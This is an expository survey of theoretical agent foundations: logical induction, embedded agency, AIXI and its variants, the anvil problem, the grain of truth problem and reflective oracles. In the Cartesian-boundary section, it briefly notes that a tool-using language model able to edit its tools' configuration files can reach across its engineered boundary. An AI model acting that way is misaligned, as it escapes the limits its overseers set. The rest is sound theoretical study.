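The trader gains 20 cents either way. This doesn't depend on what φ is about or on whether anyone ever proves or refutes it. If the prices stay the same and the trader buys a pair every day, after 100 days it has paid $80 for shares worth $100. Its valuation never falls below zero and grows without bound, so it exploits the market. If the two prices summed to more than $1, it would sell both instead.

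Other traders have to risk a loss before they profit. Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents until it is proved on day 10, and the price doesn't change after that. A trader that buys one share a day could be down $4.50 on day 9, in the truth assignments that make the sentence false. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1 and the trader gains 50 cents a day. A gambler who doubles his stake after every loss does not count as an exploiter, because his possible losses have no limit.

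The criterion forbids only unlimited profit. If the reasoner left the 20-cent gap open for a million days and then closed it for good, the trader buying one pair a day would make $200,000 and no more. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days does not affect whether it satisfies the criterion. A logical inductor can therefore be arbitrarily wrong about anything for any finite period.

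"Logical Induction" also proves that some program satisfies the criterion. On day n, the program takes the first n traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders. It includes versions of each trader with a loss limit of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and gives the kth trader with limit $b a weight of 1/2^(k+b). With these weights, all the traders together can never lose more than $2. The program then searches for prices at which this weighted combination gains almost nothing, and the continuity rule guarantees that such prices exist. No single trader can make unlimited profit at these prices, because the others can lose at most $2 between them and so the combination would make unlimited profit too.

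The criterion, however, requires only the traders to be fast. It places no limit on how long the reasoner takes to set a day's prices, and this program has to run the traders it is guarding against and then search for prices. It is bounded only in the sense that a computer could in principle run it.

### What survives

According to the classical argument, an agent that no bookmaker can exploit has consistent probabilities. If the bookmakers are limited to polynomial time, the same conclusion holds in the limit. The agent is then a logical inductor, whose probabilities are treated as prices at which traders can buy and sell. Every price converges, because a trader could buy low and sell high forever if a price kept swinging between, say, 40 and 60 cents. The limiting prices are fully consistent. Theorems cost $1, contradictions cost nothing, and if two sentences exclude each other, the price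 of "one or the other" is the sum of their prices. The inductor is therefore logically omniscient in the limit. Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute have limiting prices strictly between $0 and $1.

A program could get theorems right in the limit, though, just by giving every sentence probability 0 and switching to 1 whenever it found a proof. Logical inductors are more interesting because they can be right before there is a proof. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all inputs. Running it on input n proves the sentence "the output on n is 0, 1 or 2", but this might take 1 day for the first input, 10 for the second and 100 for the third. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows. If it didn't, a trader could buy a share whenever the price was too low, wait for the proof,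 collect $1 and start again, never risking more than $1 at a time.

The result holds for any sequence of theorems that a polynomial-time program can generate, however hard they are to prove. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough others. The result is the theory's most useful replacement for omniscience because it describes an agent that correctly predicts the behavior of programs it has no time to run.

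An inductor uses frequencies when it can find no pattern. If no efficient method predicts certain very late digits of pi, its probability that such a digit is a 7 approaches 10 percent. It is also calibrated in the limit, meaning that about 80 percent of the sentences to which it assigns a probability of about 80 percent turn out to be true, provided that this frequency converges. The frequency may not converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where a single unpredictable digit decides whether a whole block is true. A probability of 50 percent is reasonable for each sentence, but after a long block of true sentences, far more than half of the sentences so far have been true.

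They collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted in a reasoner of this kind. They designed logical inductors to have two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow, including a form of trust in one's own future beliefs. That ten properties follow from two is good evidence that the criterion captures something real about reasoning under limits. One of the remaining five requires a reasoner to become certain of a true generalization as it sees more and more instances. No computable method can do this if its beliefs become consistent in the limit. In the example of the slow program, the price of each instance goes to $1, but the price of "the output is always 0, 1 or 2" stays below $1 forever, because the axioms don't prove it.

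### What is lost

The authors are frank about the costs. They call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and describe its runtime as "abysmal". Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version of the work, list the drawbacks:

- The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently.
- It makes no decisions, including decisions about what to think about.
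- Its good properties hold only in the limit or asymptotically, with poor bounds on how fast they arrive.
- It may reason badly about suppositions that contradict logic.
- It may fail to give new theories credit for explaining old evidence.

Faster hardware would not remove the problem with convergence. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. Another program could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking the price against smaller and smaller margins. If the sentence is a theorem, the search finds a proof. If not, the price settles below $1, so for some small enough margin it will be outside the margin after the calculated day. Since no program can decide whether every sentence is a theorem, no program can calculate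 these days for any logical inductor. Better bounds may still exist for restricted classes of sentences.

An inductor also has no obvious mechanism for directing its computation toward a chosen problem, the way a mathematician can spend a week on questions related to Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). Garrabrant and colleagues speculated that a separate program could allocate computing time, using a partly trained inductor to estimate which facts are likely to be relevant, but they had not worked this out.

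Suppositions that contradict logic matter because agents have to make choices. An agent that follows a fixed program and is choosing among three actions has to ask what would happen if it took each one. It will take only one, so the other two suppositions contradict facts about what its program outputs. An inductor's beliefs about such cases are probably reasonable until the theorems rule those cases out, but the authors could not prove this.

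In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch, a co-inventor of logical induction, and David Krueger make a different complaint, that the theory gives no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do and no usable estimate of the computation a given task requires. This may be the more serious gap for safety. The criterion guarantees that an inductor will eventually learn certain things, but someone deciding whether a system is safe to run would want to know what it can't yet work out.

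Levine suggests using logical induction where FairBot's search for a proof is too crude, so that an agent could assign a probability to "my opponent will cooperate" before finding a proof. The theorems about logical induction support this best when the opponent belongs to a long series of programs that share a pattern. They give no guarantee about the probability the agent will have assigned by the time it must act against an unfamiliar program it meets only once.

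Garrabrant et al. expected logical inductors to be useful mainly as a standard of comparison. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, but its basic scheme of weighing many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is common in practical machine learning. They hoped logical induction could be adapted in a similar way, perhaps with a small set of very fast traders in a narrow domain, but left whether this would work as an empirical question.

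### No program can be omniscient about arithmetic

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no single computable set of probabilities for arithmetic can be consistent from the start. Such a set would be better than probabilities that become consistent only in the limit. The paper follows the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wanted a logic of induction with a language rich enough for science and probabilities that a learning machine could use.

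Their first result concerns a framework that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982. The framework gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, and it sets the probability that some number has a property to the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. No formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can compute them. If a formula could define them, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible.

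Mercier and colleagues then weaken the requirements so that a probability assignment only has to give 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and add up correctly for sentences that the axioms show to be incompatible. These requirements amount to little more than logical omniscience. A program's guesses can converge on some of these assignments, but no program can compute any of them to a stated accuracy.

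To see why, suppose a program could. A second program could then go through the sentences of arithmetic in order, adding either the sentence or its negation to a list. It would add whichever it first found to leave the whole list with a positive probability, and at least one of the two always does. The list would be consistent and would settle every question in arithmetic. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that no program can produce such a list.

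This rules out a logically omniscient machine for arithmetic, whatever its speed or memory. Logical induction remains possible because an inductor's daily prices are computable but not yet consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues' program assigns positive prices to only finitely many sentences each day, so it gives infinitely many theorems probability 0. Its limiting prices are consistent but not computable, which is the combination that Mercier and colleagues show to be possible.

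Mercier and colleagues do not discuss logical induction, but they are critical of probabilities that a program can only approach in the limit. They write that without a guarantee of accuracy at any finite stage, "a miss here is as good as a mile". Statisticians also rely on results about the limit, but they usually have some idea of how fast their estimates improve. The criticism seems a little harsh on logical inductors, which learn to predict theorems before proofs are available, whereas an arbitrary sequence of guesses that converges may be worthless until very late. But nobody can say in general when an inductor's prices become trustworthy.

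Mercier and colleagues suggest a weaker requirement, such as that an agent be certain of B only once it has learned both A and that A implies B. Garber proposed a similar requirement in 1983. Mercier and colleagues also point out that physics and statistics need a richer language than arithmetic, which would probably make useful computable probabilities even harder to find.

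## The Cartesian boundary between agent and world

A logical inductor only sets prices, but a theory of an agent that acts on its beliefs must also specify where the agent stands in relation to the world. Most theories place it outside. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, describes the usual arrangement, in which sensory information passes from the environment to the agent, motor commands pass back, and nothing else crosses the boundary. The name recalls Descartes, who thought that mind and matter were separate substances. A psychedelic mushroom violates the boundary because it changes how a person thinks as well as what the person sees.

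*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei, a dualistic agent, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold in his mind the whole game and every other game he might be playing. Emmy, an embedded agent, acts in the real world. She is part of the environment she wants to improve, is made of the same material as the rest of it, and is much too small to store an accurate model of it. Embedded agents also lack clean input and output channels, and can reason about and improve themselves. These features are related. For example, a world much larger than Emmy may contain copies of her, which makes it unclear which outputs count as hers.

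The boundary gives an agent three separate advantages:

- Nothing in the world can alter it. Alexei may lose the game, but the game can't change how he thinks.
- Its actions need no physical explanation. The agent treats its next action as a free input to the world, and never as an event that the world's own laws produce.
- It can be larger than the world it models, so it has room for a complete description of that world and of many rivals.

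An agent can have some of these without the others. A chess program on a laptop has the first two, but it can't store every possible game. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) uses "Cartesian agency" for a language model joined to an engineered layer of tools. Engineers have built a boundary of sorts in such a system, but a model that can edit its tools' configuration files can reach across it.

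Suppose an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $10. To compare the options, it needs the expected payoff given that it takes the $5, but that event has probability zero, so the standard formula divides by zero. A Cartesian agent avoids this problem because its choice needs no physical explanation, so it never has to predict what it will choose. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a little uncertainty about its choice solves the problem for an embedded agent. If the agent thinks it would take an unusual action only after a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, the formula gives an answer, but that answer is the expected payoff for an agent with damaged circuits.

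### AIXI in one line

Hutter's ideal agent AIXI has all three advantages. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its simplest version in one line. Here the parentheses after "max" and Σ show what each ranges over:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The symbols have these meanings:

- k is the current step and m is the last step of the agent's life.
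- aₖ is the action at step k, and oₖ and rₖ are the observation and the reward that the environment sends back.
- q is a program that takes in actions and puts out observations and rewards. Each program is one hypothesis about how the environment works.
- U is a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. The last sum includes only those programs for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. They have to reproduce everything the agent has seen so far, followed by the imagined future under consideration.
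- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits.

The weights 2^(−ℓ(q)) form Ray Solomonoff's universal prior. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simple worlds start out more probable than complicated ones. The alternating max and Σ resemble exhaustive search in chess. AIXI works backward from the end of its lifetime, choosing the best action at each of its own turns and averaging over the environment's possible responses.

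AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration, because its planning accounts for what it would learn. Suppose it faces two levers, and its history is consistent with only two programs, one of 100 bits and one of 103. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. Under both programs, the left lever always gives a reward of 1. The right lever always gives 0 under the shorter program and 5 under the longer one. With one pull remaining, the right lever's expected reward is only 5/9, so AIXI pulls the left. With three pulls remaining, it tries the right lever first. If it gets 5, it keeps pulling that lever and collects 15 in total. If it gets 0, it has ruled out the longer program and collects 2 from the left lever. The expected total is 31/9, or about 3.4, compared with 3 from pulling only the left lever.

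According to Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI is optimal in that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. It need not do best in any particular environment. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) adds that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it avoids. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe an extreme case, the "dogmatic" prior, under which an agent strongly believes that any departure from some fixed policy will bring zero reward forever. As long as the policy yields reasonably high reward, the agent follows it and never finds out that this belief is wrong. Because program length depends on the choice of U, a perverse choice of U is enough to produce such a prior. These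 limits on AIXI's guarantees apply even when the Cartesian boundary holds.

AIXI can't run on any computer, whereas Shannon's perfect chess player would finish on a large enough one. AIXI has to find every program that reproduces its history, and some programs run forever without producing the next symbol. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) points out that there is no general way to determine which programs will halt.

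A function is limit-computable if some program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, though it may never be possible to confirm that it has. Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable in 2012. Leike and Hutter (2015) corrected this in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proving that AIXI is not limit-computable by default. They also proved that a version that only has to come within a small margin ε of the best expected reward is limit-computable.

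Even so, the formula was an important step. Once someone fixes U, the lifetime, and the possible actions and percepts (observations with their rewards), it determines what the agent does, except when actions tie. Hutter contrasts this with Bayesian statistics, which leaves the choice of prior open. This precision let people prove theorems about AIXI and find exact faults in it, as critics did with its reward signal. Genewein and colleagues, a group that includes Hutter, still treat AIXI as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence, though they grant that it has not been the main driver of modern AI. Demski and Garrabrant use it partly as a foil and partly as a model of what they want. They feel that they understand how Alexei works and would like to understand Emmy equally well.

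### The anvil

The best-known complaint about AIXI is that it would destroy itself by experimenting. *Anvil Problem* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI and its computable variant AIXItl would eventually drop anvils on their own heads out of curiosity.

The problem comes from the formula's "max" over AIXI's own actions at every step up to m. Because of it, in every future AIXI considers, it keeps choosing the best available action with its memory intact. No program q can describe a world in which the anvil stops AIXI from choosing, because the max selects the actions and q does not.

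AIXI can still represent something like death. Under some programs, the reward is zero forever after the anvil falls. Meulemans and colleagues also note that the probabilities in this kind of world-model may sum to less than 1, and that one can interpret the missing probability as the chance that the world ends, and the agent with it. AIXI could therefore learn to avoid anvils as it would a bad lever, if it got suitable evidence before a fatal experiment. But it can't represent an anvil that damages its memory or its way of choosing.

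*The Problem with AIXI* presents the dispute as a dialogue. One speaker thinks the right rewards would be enough and cites Hutter's suggestion that a person watch AIXI and press a reward button when it does the right thing. The person could lower the reward as soon as AIXI began to lift the anvil. The other speaker answers that punishment is too late once the anvil has fallen, and that AIXI would still be confident that injuries to its body never corrupt its memories. Both seem right, since such training can deal with the dangers trainers foresee but gives AIXI no general reason to protect its hardware from the ones they miss.

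AIXItl considers only programs up to a fixed length and runs each for a limited time, but it is still outside its world, so limiting the agent's computing power doesn't remove the problem. One approximation of AIXI learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being told the rules. These successes don't show that the boundary is harmless, because nothing in a game like Pac-Man can rewrite the program playing it. Hutter also imagined an AIXI brain in a humanoid robot, with a reward that depended partly on its battery and the condition of its body. He left open whether such a robot could learn self-preservation or would need some of it built in.

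An agent with perfect memory never needs to act at random, because some deterministic rule does at least as well. This can change when the boundary no longer protects the agent's memory. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) lets the environment modify that memory and shows that in certain environments only truly random behavior is optimal. A puzzle from game theory shows how forgetting can have this effect. A driver will pass two identical exits and can't remember at either one whether he has already passed the other. The first exit is worth 0 to him, the second 4, and driving past both is worth 1. He gets 0 if he always exits and 1 if he never does, but if he drives on with probability 2/3 at each exit, he gets 4/3 on average.

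### An agent that predicts its own actions

An obvious way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its actions and percepts together, as one sequence that a single set of laws produces. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) observe in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that people usually assumed this would fail but had not proved it. MIRI researchers took the failure for granted and went on to build a more elaborate embedded AIXI with reflective oracles, devices that let an agent reason about others as powerful as itself.

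They call their version joint AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that generate the whole interleaved history a₁e₁a₂e₂…, where eₜ is the percept at step t. To predict the next percept, it divides one probability by another:

ξ(eₜ | history, aₜ) = ξ(history, aₜ, eₜ) / ξ(history, aₜ)

Here ξ is the universal mixture, an average of all the hypotheses that gives simpler ones more weight. The agent plans to maximize expected reward, as AIXI does.

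Unlike ordinary AIXI, joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence. Suppose two hypotheses remain and are equally probable. Under one, the agent presses a button 90 percent of the time and the button pays. Under the other, the agent presses it 10 percent of the time and it doesn't pay. Ordinary AIXI would put the chance of a payment at 50 percent. Joint AIXI would count pressing the button as evidence for the first hypothesis, and so put the chance at 90 percent. Wyeth and Hutter identify this as a form of evidential decision theory, which rates an action by what learning of it would indicate. This is sensible if the agent's choice and the button's behavior have a common cause, but otherwise it looks like wishful thinking.

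Wyeth and Hutter prove their negative theorem for nearly the simplest possible environment, in which the agent outputs 0 or 1, observes nothing, and receives a reward equal to its output. For some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI fails to learn this rule. As the sequence gets longer, the probability it assigns to the full sequence of correct rewards, given the actions, goes to zero. For ordinary AIXI, that probability never falls below some fixed positive number, because one of its hypotheses is that the reward copies the action, and that hypothesis has a fixed initial weight.

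The proof relies on a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, who found that the universal mixture can fail to predict every second bit of a sequence even when each of those bits repeats the one before. No program can generate such a sequence, because the mixture learns to predict any sequence that a program can generate.

The positive theorem requires normalizing the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol, which can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. If the mixture gives 0.6 to a 1 and 0.1 to a 0, normalizing divides both by 0.7, which gives about 0.86 and 0.14. Joint AIXI then learns every deterministic environment that AIXI considers, meaning that the probability it gives to the correct next percept approaches 1 whatever the actions are, provided that the interaction never ends.

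Both theorems apply to the environment that copies the action, because it is deterministic, and together they show what goes wrong on the bad sequences. Joint AIXI without normalization keeps reserving some probability for the sequence ending. It does not come to expect the wrong reward, since rescaling the two probabilities could not correct that. Normalization fixes the problem, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that the normalized mixture is still limit-computable. But the positive theorem does not establish how fast the agent learns. Wyeth and Hutter also doubt that it extends to environments with randomness, though this is an open problem.

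Both theorems allow an adversary to choose the actions. Wyeth and Hutter made this assumption because joint AIXI's maximization is probably harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so its actions need not match what any of them predicts. Meulemans and colleagues similarly point out that when joint AIXI interacts with a simple environment, the resulting history may lie outside its hypotheses, which is one form of the grain of truth problem.

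However, a real joint AIXI would choose its own actions, and nobody knows whether it would ever produce a bad sequence. It might well avoid doing so in the copying environment. An agent that settled on outputting 1 would generate the history 1, 1, 1, 1, ..., which a short program can produce and the mixture easily learns. But no one has proved that joint AIXI settles on 1, or that it behaves well in reasonable environments generally. The widespread assumption that this kind of embedding fails is also unproved.

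### An agent made of bits on the world's tape

Joint AIXI drops only the assumption that the agent's actions need no explanation. The world still can't alter the agent, and the agent's computation still happens outside the world. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the rest of the boundary in two stages.

In the space-embedded version, the agent's code and memory are part of the environment. At each step the agent proposes the program it will run next, and the environment returns the program the agent will actually run, which may be different or broken. A separate machine with unlimited computing power still runs that program.

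If an environment's rewards can depend on the agent's code, then for any agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent a reward of 1 at each step. So no agent can do as well as all others in every environment, even in the long run. With the boundary in place, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an agent that is "weakly asymptotically optimal", meaning roughly that the gap between its expected reward and the best available shrinks to zero on average over time. That guarantee requires that the environment depend on the agent only through its actions.

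In the space-time-embedded version, the environment also does the agent's computing. Orseau and Ring picture the world as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The world uses this tape like any other. If πₜ is the content of the agent's tape at step t, the value of a history is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

where ρ gives the probability that the world turns the earlier contents into πₜ, u is the utility of the history so far, and γₜ determines how much step t counts. The best agent is the starting string π₁, up to a fixed length, with the highest value. AIXI's formula has a "max" at every step, but here the only maximization is over the starting string. After that the laws of the world determine everything, including whether the agent survives.

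Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells. It scores 1 at each step while a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", stays intact. Moving patterns called gliders can drift in from outside and destroy the heart. The best starting square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. If the square is large enough, it may have to learn to dodge gliders.

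| Agent | Can the world alter it? | Does it predict its own actions? | Where does its computing happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | No | Outside the world |
| Joint AIXI | No | Yes, together with its percepts | Outside the world |
| Space-embedded agent | Yes, both code and memory | It can predict changes to its code | Outside the world |
| Space-time-embedded agent | Yes, completely | Only if doing so raises its value | Inside the world |

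Wyeth and Hutter grant that the space-time version seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they object that it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. The objection seems fair, because the equation specifies almost nothing about how the winning string learns or plans, whereas AIXI's formula specifies both. Orseau and Ring also admit that "we greatly lack insight into" ρ, which represents our universe. Still, the definition does avoid packing the agent's destruction into an unexplained residual term, since anyone who supplied ρ and u could in principle calculate how much utility would be lost if an anvil fell on the agent.

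They also avoid the problem of self-reference, which an embedded agent faces when it calculates the consequences of its own calculations. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, agree that Orseau and Ring's framework fits the real world better than the traditional one. But they found that one naive approach to self-reference, in a model based on formal logic, lets an agent put off an important task forever. Orseau and Ring answer that the best string will handle self-reference to whatever extent is worthwhile. That is true by definition, but someone still has to find the string. Orseau and Ring's formula finds it by comparing every possible starting string from outside the world, so the boundary now separates the world from the designer. They acknowledge that real programmers are part of the environment too.

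## The assumption that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses

AIXI's guarantees depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. A Bayesian agent predicts with a weighted mixture of its hypotheses. If the true environment starts with a weight of 1/1,000, the mixture gives every possible history at least 1/1,000 of its true probability. This limits how long the agent can be badly wrong. It can give the next event half its true probability nine times, but a tenth time would reduce the probability of the whole history to 1/1,024 of its true value, which is below the minimum, unless the agent had given other events in that history more than their true probability. If the true environment has a weight of zero, there is no such limit.

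Adding hypotheses helps with many environments but not with those that contain other agents like the learner. AIXI considers every computable environment, but no program can compute AIXI's own choices, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI. Weaker agents have the same problem. An agent that averages over all programs that finish within a million steps needs far more than a million steps to do so, so its hypotheses don't include a copy of itself. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) conclude that realizability works only when the agent is more expressive than its environment. They consider it especially doubtful for AI systems that act for different users and have to learn about one another.

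### Two players and a missing strategy

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who know the game they are repeating but not each other's strategies. Suppose each player gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use, and always plays the best reply to its beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play then comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that same class.

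*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the problem with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a fixed round or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The fixed round may be the first, or there may be none. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the other is using, the best reply is also in the class. This is no longer true once the class includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

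To see why, suppose Alice thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Bob always defects and a 10 percent chance that he plays tit-for-tat. A reward that comes one round later counts 90 percent as much.

| Alice's strategy | Total if Bob always defects | Total if Bob plays tit-for-tat | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10 | 14 | 10.4 |
| Cooperate until Bob defects, then defect forever | 9 | 30 | 11.1 |
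| Defect once, then cooperate if Bob cooperated in round 1, and otherwise keep defecting | 10 | 29.3 | 11.9 |

The last strategy is the best reply, but it isn't in the class, because no strategy there defects first and cooperates later. If Bob has the same beliefs about Alice, both defect in round 1, each concludes that the other always defects, and they defect forever. Yet if Alice had cooperated in round 1, Bob would have switched to cooperation in round 2. Adding the missing strategy to the class doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the best reply given beliefs about the larger class may be yet another strategy outside it.

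*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) mentions two easy but unhelpful choices of strategy class. A class with one equilibrium strategy per player has a grain of truth, but leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best reply, but is too large for any prior to give each strategy positive probability.

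### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

If Alice's program tries to predict Bob's by running it, and Bob's does the same to hers, neither ever finishes. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed giving all the programs access to one imaginary device, a reflective oracle. A program can ask the oracle whether a program T, run on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number p. T may also consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. If T might run forever, the oracle treats the probability of that happening as if it belonged to one output or the other.

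Randomizing lets the oracle avoid contradictions. Leike and colleagues describe a program that queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite. Always answering yes would be wrong because the program would always output 0, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the only case in which the oracle may randomize.

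The same device lets an agent choose its best action without becoming more powerful than its environment. Suppose going left is worth 0.7 to the agent and going right 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the construction that Leike and colleagues use, the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of left − value of right + 1) / 2,

which here is 0.55. It asks the oracle whether this exceeds 1/2 and goes left if the answer is yes. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer either way, which does no harm. The agent has used only random bits and the oracle, and the programs it considers as hypotheses may use those too. Reflective AIXI, a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are programs with access to the oracle, therefore belongs to its own hypothesis class, and two such agents can each consider the other.

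Researchers still dispute whether this solves the grain of truth problem. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. Kosoy and Pathak still call the problem open because they want a "general and natural" class of strategies. The formal problem looks solved, and the remaining disagreement is probably about whether a class that depends on an imaginary device counts as natural.

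### What the oracle bought

The main gain was in computability. Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable by describing a program that keeps revising its answers. At stage k, it chooses rough answers to the first k queries and checks them by running the programs in those queries for k steps. It then tries to extend those answers to the next stage, and backtracks if no extension is consistent. The answers eventually settle. Leike and colleagues compare the program to an "anytime algorithm", which gives a preliminary answer of unknown accuracy whenever it is stopped.

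Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness, mainly because it too has an anytime algorithm, which exact AIXI lacks by default. Its serious limitation, they say, is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear what it implies about an agent that improves itself.

The repair also adds the assumption that all the agents consult the same oracle. This matters because a game can have several equilibria, and a shared oracle in effect determines one for all of them. Agents that ran separate approximations would need some other reason to expect the same equilibrium.

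A grain of truth is also not enough when the players don't know the game. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two-thirds of the time and the second one-third, though either could win every round by adapting to the other's routine. Neither changes, because each has a dogmatic prior in favor of its own routine. Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. If all the players do this, the probability that each is playing nearly a best reply approaches 1 as time goes to infinity, even in an unknown game.

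### Agents that predict themselves

Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that the agent predicts its own future behavior instead of searching through every sequence of actions, and chooses the action with the highest predicted value. Self-AIXI therefore requires realizability for its hypotheses about its own policy as well as those about its environment. Wyeth and Hutter note that the 2023 paper assumes an optimal policy is among the policies the agent considers, without specifying a class for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct such a class.

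According to *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), the original proof that Self-AIXI becomes optimal in the limit made other unjustified assumptions too. The paper fixes this by having the agent take a random action with a small fixed probability, which is enough to prove that it becomes nearly optimal. Some fix of this kind seems natural for an agent that relies on predicting its own actions, because if it expects to waste an opportunity later, it will see no point in creating one now and may never find out that its prediction was wrong.

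Self-AIXI still treats its own policy and its environment as independent. Meulemans and colleagues drop this assumption in their 2025 framework, Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence. Each hypothesis is a whole "universe" that contains the agent, so the agent's actions are evidence about everything else, as in joint AIXI. Unlike joint AIXI, the agent has a grain of truth, because it uses a reflective oracle. Its hypotheses include every computable universe.

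Because the prior gives more weight to short programs, it favors universes in which other agents resemble the one doing the reasoning. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, but describing two copies of the same agent takes only slightly more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to approximate "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each agent's policy is nearly a best reply to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. Such an equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium, and it doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because each policy is judged only against the agent's own beliefs. Like reflective AIXI, the framework also requires unlimited computing power.

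### Hypotheses that leave things open

The other way to relax the assumption is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. For example, "every second bit repeats the one before" leaves the remaining bits open. Formally, this hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions under which the rule holds. The true distribution must be in the set, but the agent does not need a hypothesis that singles it out.

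This is the rule that joint AIXI without normalization can fail to learn. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle learns it, as well as any other computable rule that sets lower and upper bounds on the probability that the next bit is 1. The proof compares the predictor with a corrected version of itself, which moves each forecast that breaks the bounds to the nearest permitted value. With the oracle, the corrected version is also in the predictor's hypothesis class, so the predictor can do worse than the corrected version by only a bounded total amount. If the description of the bounds plus a fixed constant comes to 100 bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss the bounds by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500 over an infinite future. The bits that the rule leaves open can come from any source.

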